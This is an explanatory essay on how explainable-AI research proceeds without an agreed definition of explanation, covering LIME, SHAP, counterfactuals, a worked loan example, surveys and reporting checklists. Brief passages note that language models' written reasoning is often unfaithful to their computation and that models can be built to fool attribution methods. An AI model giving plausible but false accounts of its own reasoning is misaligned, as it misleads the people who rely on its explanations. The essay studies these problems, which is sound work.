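# How to do research on explainable AI without an agreed definition of explanation

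## What counts as an explanation, and why researchers disagree

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on methods that help people understand how an AI model behaves and why it gives its outputs. Demand for such methods grew with deep neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers set during training, which no person can read as reasons. Some researchers build interpretable models, whose decision rule is simple enough for its intended readers to follow directly, such as a short list of rules or a points system. Others take a model that was not designed to be read directly and explain it afterwards, which the field calls post-hoc explanation.

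Researchers in explainable AI have no agreed definition of explanation. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, reviewed about 400 contributions and found no common understanding of what explainability is. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, still found no consensus on what constitutes an explanation. Suppose one team shows that its explanations closely match a model's behaviour and another shows that doctors like its explanations. Both claim progress on "explanation", but without an agreed definition nobody can say which team made more.

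The two teams disagree about which notion of explanation to use. A notion of explanation is a view of what an explanation is, what it explains, who it is for and what purpose it serves. The thing being explained is the explanation target, which can be one output, a model's general behaviour, its internal computation or the data behind it. The person the explanation is for is a stakeholder, such as a developer, a user, an auditor or someone affected by a decision.

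### The main families of explanation

Feature attribution gives each input feature a score for its part in an output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, one of the two tools that dominate the discussion. LIME explains one prediction at a time. It makes many copies of the input with different parts switched off (words in a text, patches in an image), runs the model on each copy, and fits a linear model with only a few terms to the results, with copies closer to the original counting more. The weights of the linear model are the explanation. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier distinguished Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with 94% accuracy on held-out data, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with Christianity or atheism.

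*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which scores features using a method from cooperative game theory. SHAP reveals the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the model's expected output, and averages those changes over every possible order. Lundberg and Lee proved that, once an analyst has defined what it means for a feature to be missing, only one set of additive scores has all three of these properties: the scores add up to the model's output, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when a change to the model increases its contribution.

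A counterfactual explanation describes a smallest change to the input that would change the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the standard example of a bank that refused a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000.

Concept-based methods replace raw features with ideas that people use. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) describes one such method. To study stripes, for example, an analyst collects photographs of striped things and a second set of random photographs, runs both through the network, and trains a simple classifier to separate the activity they cause in one layer. The direction that separates the two sets represents "striped", and researchers can then measure how strongly an output depends on it.

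Free-text reasons are sentences, often written by a language model about its own answer. They are easy to read, which can make them convincing even when they misrepresent the model. Researchers therefore distinguish faithfulness, the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour, from plausibility, the extent to which it seems convincing to a person, whether or not it is faithful. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that many plausible stories can rationalise any behaviour after the fact, and that the step-by-step reasoning language models write out is typically unfaithful to their computation.

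The last family studies internal computation, and most of this work is now called mechanistic interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to scattered efforts to see what individual parts of a network respond to, which found, for example, that early layers of an image classifier detect edges. By mid-2024 researchers were applying sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a small number of active features, to models with billions of parameters. A LIME user wants to know about one output, while a mechanistic researcher may want to know how the model works in general.

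Even this list is open to dispute. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) counts four major families and leaves out internal computation. Moshkovitz and colleagues add data attribution, which traces an output to training examples.

### One refusal, three correct answers

An invented case shows how far the notions can part even when the model is trivial. A lender computes

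score = 2 × income + savings − 3 × missed payments

and approves anyone who scores at least 4. Income runs from 0 to 6, savings from 0 to 3 and missed payments from 0 to 4, in units that do not matter here. An applicant with an income of 3, savings of 1 and 2 missed payments scores 6 + 1 − 6 = 1, and the lender refuses. Why?

Feature attribution needs something to compare the applicant with. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that each feature's attribution is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. Suppose we replace the average with a single reference applicant who has income 4, savings 2 and missed payments 0, and who scores 10. Income then gets 2 × (3 − 4) = −2, savings get −1 and missed payments get −6. These add up to −9, the difference between the applicant's score of 1 and the reference score of 10, so by this method missed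 payments account for most of the difference.

The counterfactual answer gives changes that would have led to approval. Either one fewer missed payment or an income higher by 1.5 would have been enough on its own. The applicant cannot undo a missed payment, so only the income change is useful as advice. Raising savings alone would not work, because they would have to reach 4 and the scale stops at 3.

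A third notion comes from logic. A sufficient reason is a smallest set of input values that guarantees the output whatever the other inputs are. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, define it for classifiers with yes/no features, and the idea carries over to the lender's ranges. Hold income at 3 and missed payments at 2, and the best possible savings lift the score only to 3, so the refusal stands. Neither value is enough without the other, and no pair that includes savings works. Income together with missed payments is therefore the only sufficient reason. (Uniqueness is a feature of this case. In one of Darwiche and Hirth's examples a college applicant called Greg has two: he passed the entrance exam and had applied before, and he passed the exam and had work experience.)

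All three answers are correct, but they differ. Savings have a negative score in the attribution and are not part of the sufficient reason. Income's attribution score is a third of the score for missed payments, yet income is the only single thing the applicant could change. More computation would not settle which answer is the real explanation, because the model is already fully known and nobody has made a mistake.

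### Definitions that conflict

Published definitions differ on which of these answers count as explanations and which is best. Lundberg and Lee define an explanation as "any interpretable approximation of the original model", and add that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. By that definition, the lender's formula is a better explanation than anything in the previous section, and "one missed payment fewer" hardly qualifies as one, because it doesn't approximate the model.

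Wachter and colleagues observe that "explanation" in the literature usually meant an attempt to convey an algorithm's internal logic. They propose counterfactuals instead, which are statements about how a decision depends on external facts, and they treat these as full explanations. A lender can give a counterfactual without disclosing its formula.

Montavon and colleagues, quoted in *XAI Handbook* (Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues, 2021), offer a third definition, that an explanation is the collection of interpretable features that contributed to a decision. The feature attribution fits this definition well. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) rejects this kind of definition as too narrow because people often demand more than a collection of features.

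For Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, a model is explainable to a particular audience when the reasons and details that come with it let that audience follow how it works. Whether an answer to the loan question counts as an explanation then depends on who is asking. The formula may explain the refusal to a credit analyst but not to an applicant who doesn't know what a weighted sum is. Later work also makes explanation depend on context and goal. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) defines an explanation as information that contributes to a representative of a target group understanding a given thing, in a given context and with a given goal.

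The view that what counts as an explanation depends on the audience seems closest to how people use the word. Its drawback is that two researchers with different audiences can no longer disagree about whether something is an explanation, because each is describing a different case.

Researchers also disagree about the role of causation in explanation. *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (2026) argues that the field lacks consensus because researchers neglect the causal model that their questions presuppose. Palacio and colleagues consider causation very important but hold that some questions deserving an explanation are not causal. Wachter and colleagues say that their counterfactuals require no knowledge of the world's causal structure.

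Some of the disagreement is only about words. Palacio and colleagues compiled a table of definitions in which one group defines explanation as the degree to which an observer can understand the reasons behind a decision, and another defines interpretation in almost the same way. In *Systematic Literature Review*, Altukhi and Pradhan (2025) found 15 definitions of XAI in 19 studies of its use in education, but three of the 15 are near-copies of one sentence about human experts understanding results. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 people from industry and academia. Ten of them said that explainability concerns a model's outputs, regardless of what happens inside the model, and ten agreed that interpretability concerns its inner workings.

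Other disagreements would remain even if researchers agreed on vocabulary. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) describes a trade-off between completeness and understandability. The full model and its training data might explain a decision completely but would be incomprehensible, while any explanation a person can follow is only approximately right. Researchers who want different things from explanations will make that trade-off differently. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues noticed that machine-learning researchers mostly wanted help with debugging, while legal scholars wanted to know whether decisions were lawful.

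### Concepts, operational definitions and measurements

A definition in words does not specify what to measure. Concepts, operational definitions and measurements are easy to confuse. "Interpretability" is a concept. An operational definition specifies what to measure, and how, to decide whether something counts as a good explanation. A measurement is the number that results in one case.

In the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues ask that an explanation give a person qualitative understanding of how the parts of an input relate to the prediction, and they note that this depends on the audience. A computer cannot optimise that understanding, so their algorithm limits the number of features with non-zero weight to K, which is 10 in one image example. The concept is understanding, the operational definition is "no more than K features", and the measurement is a count. A list of ten features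 meets that limit even if its reader understands none of them. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this gap by calling the quantity a measure of complexity "as opposed to interpretability".

The gap is hard to close because, as Barredo Arrieta and colleagues note, it is difficult to measure objectively whether someone has understood something, but easy to count a model's parts. Researchers can therefore agree on a concept and still produce inconsistent results. Faithfulness is the best-known example, since researchers use several tests for it that can contradict one another.

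### Three levels at which definitions are missing

Moshkovitz and colleagues separate three places where a definition can be absent, and the loan helps to tell them apart.

The most general question is what an explanation is. The field's shared vocabulary doesn't specify whether a request to "explain this refusal" calls for an attribution, a counterfactual or a sufficient reason.

One level down is each type of explanation. Choosing feature attribution does not settle what an attribution is. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, sort the methods by five choices that fix their results:

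- what it means for a feature to be absent;
- what reference the input is set against;
- what path leads from the reference to the input;
- which altered inputs count as nearby;
- what quantity the method passes back through the network's layers.

Not every method makes all five choices. The first alone can lead to different SHAP attributions. An analyst can fill in an absent feature from a reference, or average over the values it tends to take given the features that are present. These two approaches agree in general only when the features are independent, which income and savings, for example, rarely are. Sarpong and Commey conclude that asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct is usually ill-posed, because it amounts to asking which mathematical properties one prefers. They also report a study by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the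 median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Concept-based methods are even looser. In the stripes example, the "concept" is whatever the analyst's photographs have in common, which may include more than stripes.

The lowest level is the free parameter, a setting that a method requires but that has no defined interpretation. LIME weights altered copies of an input by how close they are to the original, which requires setting a neighbourhood width. Where a model's behaviour curves, narrow and wide neighbourhoods produce different lines, and Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that nobody has made explicit which aspect of an explanation the width should control. Sparse autoencoders have the same problem with the setting that limits how many features can be active at once.

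The reference applicant in the loan example is a parameter of this kind. If we replace the values 4, 2 and 0 with 5, 1 and 1, which describe another applicant the lender would approve, the attribution for the same refusal becomes −4 for income, 0 for savings and −3 for missed payments. Income now contributes most to the refusal and savings contribute nothing, although the model, the refused applicant and the method are unchanged.

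Moshkovitz and colleagues present counterfactual explanation as the type that is properly defined, because "find a minimal change that alters the prediction" is an objective one can test. That is fair at the second level. The third level stays open because "minimal" needs a measure of distance, and Wachter and colleagues deliberately left that choice to the case at hand. In raw units, a change of one missed payment is smaller than a change of 1.5 in income. As a share of each feature's range, both changes are exactly a quarter, so the two counterfactuals tie.

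### Evidence from papers and practitioners

Moshkovitz and colleagues collected two kinds of evidence on how common the problem is in actual research. Both are useful, but weaker than they appear from the headline figures.

The first is a survey of 617 papers on explainability or interpretability from three machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. It selected papers using keywords and then a language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash), which also answered 20 yes/no questions about each paper's claims. On average across the conferences, 77% of papers proposed a new method as their main contribution, 56% claimed to test faithfulness, 11% claimed a formal mathematical definition of interpretability or explainability, and 11% claimed a user study. The text dates the papers to 2023–2024, but the ICLR papers in the results table are from 2024 and 2025.

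To check the labels, the researchers answered 25 randomly chosen paper-and-question pairs by hand and agreed with the model on 22 of them (88%). With so few checks, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%, and because the checks were spread over 20 questions, they are too few to show how accurate the labels are for any one question. An error rate near 12% would barely change the 77% figure, but it is as large as the two 11% figures, so those should be treated with more caution.

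The survey also counted only formal mathematical definitions, so a paper that says in careful prose what it explains, and to whom, counts as having none, although Moshkovitz and colleagues accept such prose as a problem statement. The share of papers that say what they mean by explanation is therefore probably higher than 11%. The totals do not isolate the post-hoc work that the position paper mainly criticises. Only a quarter of the papers claimed to be mainly about post-hoc explanation of black-box models, while half claimed to be mainly about models that are interpretable by construction. A smaller check on 2025 papers from a computer-vision conference and a language-processing conference found fewer formal definitions (none and 4%) and more user studies (19% and 20%). The survey did not cover venues in human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

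The second piece of evidence is a questionnaire about a recent project. Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed answers from the 34 of 43 respondents who had used post-hoc methods. They named 40 distinct methods, 16 of them in feature attribution. When asked why they had picked theirs, 52.9% cited ease of implementation or good documentation, and 29.4% cited rigorous research behind the method. The most important result is that 15 people (44.1%) did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Another 26.5% found it unclear how to set a method's parameters, which shows that problems at the lowest of the three levels occur in practice.

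With only 34 respondents, even a random sample would leave the 44.1% uncertain by about 16 points either way, and this sample was not random. About 70% of the respondents worked in academia and fewer than a fifth in industry, so the results are more representative of researchers who use explanations than of companies. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that the count of forty methods may partly reflect different tasks. Most respondents (76.5%) said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly, but the survey's researchers warn that satisfied users may have been more likely to reply, and that earlier work found practitioners enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

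The nine people left out of the analysis had used only interpretable models, whose explanations are faithful by design. Three of them also said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Nine answers are weak evidence, but they suggest that the difficulty is not limited to post-hoc methods.

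## Agreeing on terms first

Some researchers want the field to agree on its terms before it develops more methods. Results can be combined only if they concern the same thing, and readers of XAI papers often can't tell whether they do. Without shared terms, researchers also learn little when a method fails, because its designers can reply that they meant something else by "explanation".

Loose terms cause trouble outside research too. Palacio and colleagues argue that the ambiguous "right to an explanation" in EU data-protection law leaves room to bypass the law entirely. A lender required to explain a refusal could give the applicant whichever of the three answers disclosed least. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) report that "validation" means different things to machine-learning researchers, laboratories, regulators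 and businesses, and that this confusion has had documented consequences for bringing tools into clinics.

### The XAI Handbook

The *XAI Handbook* by Palacio and colleagues is the main statement of this position. It sets two requirements for a shared framework, commensurability and universality. Commensurability means methods have common measures, which require everyone to use words in the same sense. Universality means one general workflow covers every method, so researchers can describe each method's materials, operations and context in the same form. Comparisons then hold as long as the context stays the same.

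The Handbook defines explanation as describing one or more facts in a way that helps a person understand something related to them. The facts must be undisputed, such as a network's parameters or the gradient that shows how sensitive its error is to each pixel. Interpretation is the separate step of assigning meaning to the description. For example, if a heatmap of a photograph has high values on a chicken's beak, producing the map is explanation, while reading those values as a sign that the model has correctly detected a chicken is interpretation.

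The split is useful because people can agree on a description and still disagree about its meaning. In the loan example, the score of −6 for missed payments is arithmetic, but "missed payments were the main reason for the refusal" is an interpretation that depends on accepting the reference applicant. The two steps also need different evaluations. Palacio and colleagues suggest automatic tests for descriptions and tests with people for interpretations, and they recommend comparing explanations of the same kind.

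To place a method in the framework, a researcher answers three questions: what the method takes in and produces, how it gets from one to the other, and why (whether the interpretation claims a cause). Palacio and colleagues apply these questions to LIME, SHAP and MDNet, a network that writes a diagnosis from a bladder-cancer image and produces a heatmap for each word.

| | LIME | SHAP | MDNet |
|---|---|---|---|
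| What goes in | The model's input and prediction | The model's input and prediction | The model's internal activations |
| What comes out | Weights of a linear model | Weights of a linear model | A grid of attention weights for each word |
| How | Alter the input, run the model, fit a linear model | The same, with extra constraints that leave one solution | Train the attention part together with the diagnosis |
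| What the output means | Influence of a feature near this input | Average contribution of a feature | Where the model attends as it writes a word |
| Causal claim | None | None | None |

The comparison shows that LIME and SHAP have the same kinds of input and output, so their heatmaps can look alike even though the numbers mean different things. It also shows that only MDNet uses the model's internals. Palacio and colleagues consider this an advantage, since other researchers have built models that cause LIME and SHAP to give misleading explanations. None of the three methods supports a causal interpretation, which is easy to forget when a method's output has a name like "attention".

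But Palacio and colleagues compare the three methods only qualitatively. They do not compute any measure for all three, so the shared terms show where the methods differ but not which is better. They also overclaim when they write that their definition guarantees fidelity because an explanation maps undisputed facts through a well-defined function. LIME does this, and they acknowledge that it can be fooled. A well-defined function can start from true facts and still misrepresent the model, so researchers need to test fidelity separately, whatever terms they agree on.

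### The analogy with adversarial examples

Palacio and colleagues also argue from the history of neighbouring research on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a model give arbitrary outputs. After a 2013 paper described them, researchers rushed to propose defences without a clear definition of what counted as adversarial. Each team chose its own threat model, which states what an attacker has access to. Others soon showed that many of the defences did not work, and researchers began to ask for explicit threat models.

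This history does not establish that missing definitions caused the failures, so it supports a weaker conclusion than the Handbook draws. The Handbook cites two papers for these failures. The title of one, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, suggests a different fault, that defences looked strong because they hid the signal that standard attacks follow. Researchers would catch that fault with better testing, but might not with a better definition.

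The remedy was also more modest than a common vocabulary, since a field can require every paper to state its threat model without requiring all papers to use the same one. A stated threat model is useful because one successful attack within it refutes the defence. The Handbook's definition of explanation allows no such refutation, because nobody can identify a case where a description failed to "facilitate understanding" without first deciding what understanding consists of.

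### Collecting definitions, or starting from understanding

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2023), a manifesto of 27 open problems, proposes a procedure for agreeing on terms. Longo and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider attempts at definition futile or even counterproductive, but they side with those who want uniform terms. They want researchers to first collect and compare how people already use each term, then set quality criteria and judge every proposed definition against them. They warn against inventing completely new usages, which would probably add to the confusion. At a minimum, they ask authors always to state what they mean.

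Most of the difficulty is in choosing the criteria for a definition, which the manifesto leaves to other work. Lundberg and Lee's "interpretable approximation" does well if the main criterion is that a computer can check the definition, but a definition that mentions the audience does better if the main criterion is closeness to everyday speech. Researchers who disagree about what explanations are for will probably disagree about the criteria too, so the procedure may just replace a dispute over definitions with one over criteria.

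The warning about new usages also counts somewhat against the Handbook. It draws on dictionaries and earlier papers, but it reserves "interpretation" for the meaning a person gives to an explanation. Most of the practitioners in the interviews described earlier instead connected "interpretability" with a model's inner workings.

Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, build their vocabulary around the reader's understanding. They list 17 terms that papers often use interchangeably and sort most of them into properties of a system (such as transparency and interpretability), the roles that information plays (such as evidence or justification) and what people do with it (such as reasoning). They then define explainability with an equation:

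Explainability = Reasoning (Transparency | Background Knowledge)

The equation is a summary in symbols and isn't meant for calculation. The vertical bar means "given". Explainability is the process of reaching understanding by reasoning about transparent information from a model, given what the reader already knows.

A decision tree, which reaches its output through a series of questions about the input, shows how transparency, reasoning and background knowledge interact. A small tree is transparent, and it is also explainable to someone who can follow the branches and knows what the features mean. A drawing of a large tree still shows everything, but many readers can no longer reason about it. An algorithm can do part of the reasoning for them by finding a neighbouring branch that ends in a different prediction and reporting how the two differ. Readers can also lack the background knowledge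 to interpret a tree correctly. Sokol and Flach cite a study by Bell and colleagues in which a drawing of a tree misled people without technical training into thinking that the feature at the top was the most important.

Unlike the Handbook, Sokol and Flach say how to check for understanding. They suggest questioning the reader, as a teacher examines a pupil, to see whether the reader can apply the knowledge to new problems. This is closer to an operational definition, but someone still has to write the questions, and Sokol and Flach accept that researchers must first specify what counts as understanding.

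### Agreement within medicine

Researchers in a single domain might agree on terms even if the whole field can't. Kyrimi, McLachlan and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI*, tried this for health care with a Delphi study, which polls experts in rounds and revises the questions in between. They drew their questionnaire from a review of 61 papers and invited 135 people, of whom 39 took part. The panel consisted of clinicians, AI developers and a smaller group of theorists such as psychologists and philosophers. Only 18 answered both rounds; 7 answered only the first and 14 only the second.

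In the first round, the panel rated fragments of published definitions from 1 to 7. Many objected that the exercise wrongly assumed a single definition, when the meaning depends on who needs the explanation and why. Kyrimi and colleagues therefore offered a more abstract definition in the second round: "an output that assists the user to achieve his/her purpose". 69% rated it 5 or 6, but participants called it vague, and one pointed out that it did not distinguish an explanation from a prediction. That last criticism is correct, because an accurate diagnosis also assists a doctor.

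Kyrimi and colleagues then used the comments to write their final definition. It describes an explanation as a tool intended to give a user insight into how a model works, what the model is for and why it produced a particular output. They report no vote on this wording, so the agreement they measured applies only to the vague version it replaced.

The panel also rated attributes of a good explanation. Kyrimi and colleagues classed an attribute as "important and critical" if at least 80% of participants rated it 5 or higher, and nine passed:

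- purpose aware (97%);
- comprehensible and informative (94% each);
- user aware, domain aware and able to communicate uncertainty (91% each);
- context aware (88%);
- faithful (84%);
- objective (81%).

Another nine attributes were "desirable but not essential", among them robust (75%), causal (72%) and counterfactual (66%). With 32 people in the second round, the gap between "objective" and "robust" is about two people, so the boundary between critical and desirable attributes means little. Four of the nine critical attributes require an explanation to suit its purpose, user, domain or context, which largely repeats the panel's first objection. Kyrimi and colleagues invited 17 regulators, but none responded, and they did not include patients.

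Innani and colleagues chose a narrower domain, computational pathology, which applies AI to digital images of tissue. They defined seven terms in a literature review, without a panel vote, and gave each term a question and an evaluation method.

| Term | Question | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Can a pathologist follow the model directly, with no added explanation? | Inspect the model or its ordinary output |
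| Explainability | Does faithful evidence accompany the output? | Check faithfulness, stability across scanners and stains, and clinical plausibility |
| Transparency | Has the developer disclosed enough to scrutinise and monitor the system? | Compare the disclosures with a regulatory checklist |
| Causal validity | Does the highlighted feature influence the prediction? | Remove or alter the feature and measure the change |
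| Causability | Does the explanation give a pathologist a clinically useful causal understanding? | Ask experts and compare with grading criteria |
| Justifiability | Can someone reasonably defend using the system? | Review the evidence on validation, fairness and regulation |
| Contestability | Can pathologists and patients challenge the output? | Check for usable ways to inspect, override and appeal |

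The distinction between causal validity and causability shows why precise terms are useful. Suppose a heatmap highlights the edge of a pathology slide, and covering the edge changes the model's prediction. The heatmap has causal validity because the model uses the edge, but it has no causability because slide edges mean nothing in pathology. A researcher who used only the word "good" for both properties would miss the most useful finding, that the explanation is accurate but the model is flawed.

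But some of the tests overlap. Innani and colleagues propose removing highlighted regions both to check whether an explanation is faithful, which they treat as part of explainability, and to establish causal validity. They also list several measures for causal validity and warn that blacking out a region creates an unnatural image that can distort the result. Two teams could therefore accept all seven definitions and still get different answers.

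### Whether a general definition can guide measurement

The health study shows the main objection to agreeing on terms first. When the definitions were specific, the panel would not accept a single one. When Kyrimi and colleagues made the definition general enough for most to accept, it no longer separated explanations from predictions, so a researcher who adopted it would not know what to measure. The pathology terms avoid this problem because they are narrow. Agreement with established cancer grades is a workable test for a tissue image, but it doesn't help someone studying loans.

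A defender of the Handbook can answer that a general vocabulary doesn't have to supply the measurement. Its purpose is to make authors report the same information, and a reader who knows what went in, what came out and what the numbers mean can choose a suitable test. This seems right, and it is a real benefit. But a defender who argues this way gives up the larger promise of a common scale, and authors could report that information in plain words without agreeing on one definition of "explanation".

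### Whether later work adopted these vocabularies

None of these vocabularies seems to have become standard yet. Sokol and Flach quote the Handbook's definition but use their own. Kyrimi and colleagues cite the Handbook and also write their own definition. The pathology review's main reference list does not include the Handbook, the manifesto, Sokol and Flach, or the health study.

The resulting definitions differ in substance. For example, a language model might give a fluent but false reason for its answer. Kyrimi and colleagues define an explanation by what it is intended to do, so the false reason could still count as a bad explanation. Innani and colleagues require faithful evidence, so the same reason would not meet their definition of explainability.

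Individual terms have spread more easily. Innani and colleagues took the term "causability" from Holzinger and colleagues, and Sokol and Flach note that Tim Miller adopted another team's definition of explainability. These few examples don't show how common such borrowing is across the field. Researchers who write papers about definitions may be the least willing to accept someone else's, so those who only apply the methods may borrow more often.

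## Keeping several notions and reporting which one is meant

Researchers who won't adopt one another's definitions can still state which one they are using. Ehsan and Riedl go further in *Social Construction of XAI* (2022), a short workshop paper, and argue that a single definition is neither feasible nor desirable at this stage of the field. A revised version appeared under the same title in the journal *Patterns* in 2024.

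### The bicycle argument

Their argument uses three ideas from the social construction of technology, a theory of how people's actions shape what a technology becomes. They illustrate these ideas with the history of the bicycle.

Relevant social groups are the people involved in a technology or affected by it, such as riders, riders' families and mechanics. Interpretive flexibility means that these groups can have different ideas of what the technology is. The first bicycles had no brakes by design, because the young men who rode them wanted the thrill of rolling downhill on something dangerous. Closure happens when some interpretations become stable and others die out, as when the penny-farthing, with its huge front wheel, lost to bicycles with wheels of equal size. Closure still left room for variety, including today's mountain bikes, BMX bikes and electric bikes.

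Ehsan and Riedl treat language researchers and vision researchers as two such groups. Language researchers working on question answering often use "explanation" to mean a text that justifies the correct answer, while vision researchers working on object recognition often use it to mean a heatmap showing which parts of an image are associated with the predicted label. The two groups therefore evaluate explanations differently.

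The text and the heatmap differ in what they explain as well as in format. A text that justifies the correct answer need not describe the model at all, and if the model answered wrongly, the text supports an answer the model didn't give. The heatmap explains the label the model actually predicted. One test could therefore hardly be fair to both.

Ehsan and Riedl also warn that an early standard would have stifled useful work. Early researchers often assumed that explanations were for developers and data scientists, and interest in users without AI training grew later. A definition written for developers might well have discouraged that work, but a definition that mentions the audience, like Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' definition, would have left room for it. The warning therefore applies more to narrow definitions than to definitions in general.

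They are pluralists, but they deny that "anything goes" and want authors to be precise about what they mean by explainability. In the 2022 version, authors should try to justify how their notion serves some of the field's shared goals, which is easy because almost any method serves some goal that someone in the field has. In the 2024 version, authors should first identify the stakeholders the explanation is for and what they need, then justify why the chosen notion serves them.

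### Whether the analogies hold

Riders could tell that a bicycle was bad by riding it, but people who read an explanation often can't tell that it is false, because a false explanation can be just as convincing as a true one. Competition between notions of explanation could therefore favour the ones people like, whether or not they are accurate. In the questionnaire described earlier, 47.1% of respondents already gave popularity as a reason for choosing their method. This weakens an argument that Ehsan and Riedl added in 2024, that closure answers the charge of relativism because some interpretations will eventually become the norm. A norm can be wrong, and a future norm doesn't help anyone who has to compare papers now.

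The field may also never agree on a definition. Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat (2025) analysed more than 16,000 publications for *Why take an interest in the sociology of xAI science?*, an article on the website of France's data-protection authority. They found that explainable AI (XAI) has proportionally at least five times as many literature reviews as comparable topics in computer science, and that these reviews classify methods in competing ways. Nearly 60% of the 100 most-cited XAI authors had published nothing on deep learning before they entered the field, and only 10 of the 100 most-cited AI authors appear in the XAI collection.

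Berkouk and colleagues suggest that the field takes on demands that regulators, users and critics make of AI in general, and that researchers answer each new demand with new methods instead of consolidating the old ones. If so, more time won't produce agreement, because the demands will keep changing. They present this as a hypothesis, and their figures also fit a simpler explanation, that a young and fashionable field attracts newcomers and needs many reviews. Either way, readers can't count on an agreed definition soon, so it is more important for each paper to state which notion of explanation it uses.

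Ehsan and Riedl's other analogy is with "intelligence", which AI researchers never managed to define, though AI made great progress. But those researchers had tests that didn't depend on the word. A chess program wins or loses, and anyone can count how many images a classifier labels correctly. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that deep learning had such a clear signal and that explainability research lacks one. The analogy therefore shows that a field can do without an agreed concept if it has good operational definitions for narrower tasks. Researchers writing about explanations need to state which notion they mean and how someone could tell whether an explanation succeeded.

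### The five-point checklist

Moshkovitz and colleagues end *Position* with a checklist that turns this into five questions about a paper.

1. Clear definition. Do the authors define precisely what the explanation should achieve, for a particular use and stakeholder? Prose is acceptable if it specifies the explanation target and the audience. A common failure is to extract "human-understandable concepts" from a model without defining a concept.
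2. Falsifiable claims. Could some experiment refute the main claim? One example is the sanity check by Adebayo and colleagues, which randomises a trained model's parameters. If a heatmap hardly changes, it can't be showing what the model learned.
3. Faithfulness. Do the authors test whether the explanation matches the model's behaviour, using tests that fit their stated objective? A picture that looks right is not a test.
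4. Application. Do they describe a concrete use? Advising people on feasible changes that would reverse a decision is concrete, while "helps trust" is not.
5. Evaluation in context. Do they test the explanation with people in the setting it is meant for? If they can't, they may use an automatic measure that researchers have validated for the same task.

Authors can meet the first, second and fourth points of the checklist largely by thinking harder and writing more clearly, but faithfulness and evaluation in context require experiments. Evaluations with people are the rarest of these. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports a search of 18,254 papers that found only 128 (0.7%) with any human evaluation. The search relied on keywords, so it probably missed some studies, but the share would be small even if the true number were several times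 higher.

Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that perhaps no single paper will satisfy all five points, but argue that each can be achieved separately. They also argue that reviewers must start counting a well-stated problem or a good evaluation as a contribution in its own right. Otherwise, an author who spends a year on a user study will lose out to one who spends it on a new method.

The five points also suit some notions of explanation better than others. Moshkovitz and colleagues say that faithfulness may be unnecessary when a user only wants to know whether to rely on an output. They also exempt from their main criticism research that studies model internals for scientific understanding, and such research may have no practical application to describe. The checklist works best if authors can mark a point as not applicable and say why.

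### Fact Sheets and clinical guidelines

*Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2019) is an earlier and much longer tool that describes methods instead of papers. It has 36 items under five headings: 9 on what a method works with, 10 on how people use it, 11 on usability, 4 on safety and 2 on validation. The items include the explanation target, the audience, the function of the explanation, whether it supports causal conclusions, and how much it reveals about the training data.

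They filled in a sheet for LIME, and parts of it are informative. It records that LIME's explanations may change from run to run, because LIME samples its altered copies of the input at random, and that nobody has worked out how many samples would guarantee a stable result. Someone choosing a method to explain loan refusals could rule LIME out, or plan extra checks, after a few minutes of reading.

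Some other completed entries convey little. The "function" entry says that LIME mainly increases the transparency of a prediction, which is nearly a restatement of "explaining" it. The "audience" entry lists any audience as suitable for explanations of images and text. A sheet that describes a method for every possible use can't be very specific about any one of them, so it can't replace a statement about a particular study.

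Medical researchers have produced more specialised tools. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025) provides 14 items for studies of explanations in clinical decision support, starting with the purpose of the explanation. Each item is assigned to the methods, results or discussion section, which makes the checklist easy to use when writing a paper. The EQUATOR Network includes CLIX-M in its searchable collection of reporting guidelines for health research. Brankovic and colleagues call the checklist provisional and expect a panel of experts to revise it.

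CLIX-M has no item called faithfulness. For the item named "reasonableness" in the checklist and "coherence" in the explanatory text, clinicians rate on a four-point scale how well an explanation agrees with their own reasoning. The "correctness" item compares the explanation with a ground truth, which for images can mean the regions that experts know to be relevant. For the pathology model that relied on the edge of the slide, a heatmap that accurately highlighted the edge would score badly on both items, while an inaccurate one that highlighted the tumour would score well. Researchers who use CLIX-M should therefore add their own faithfulness test.

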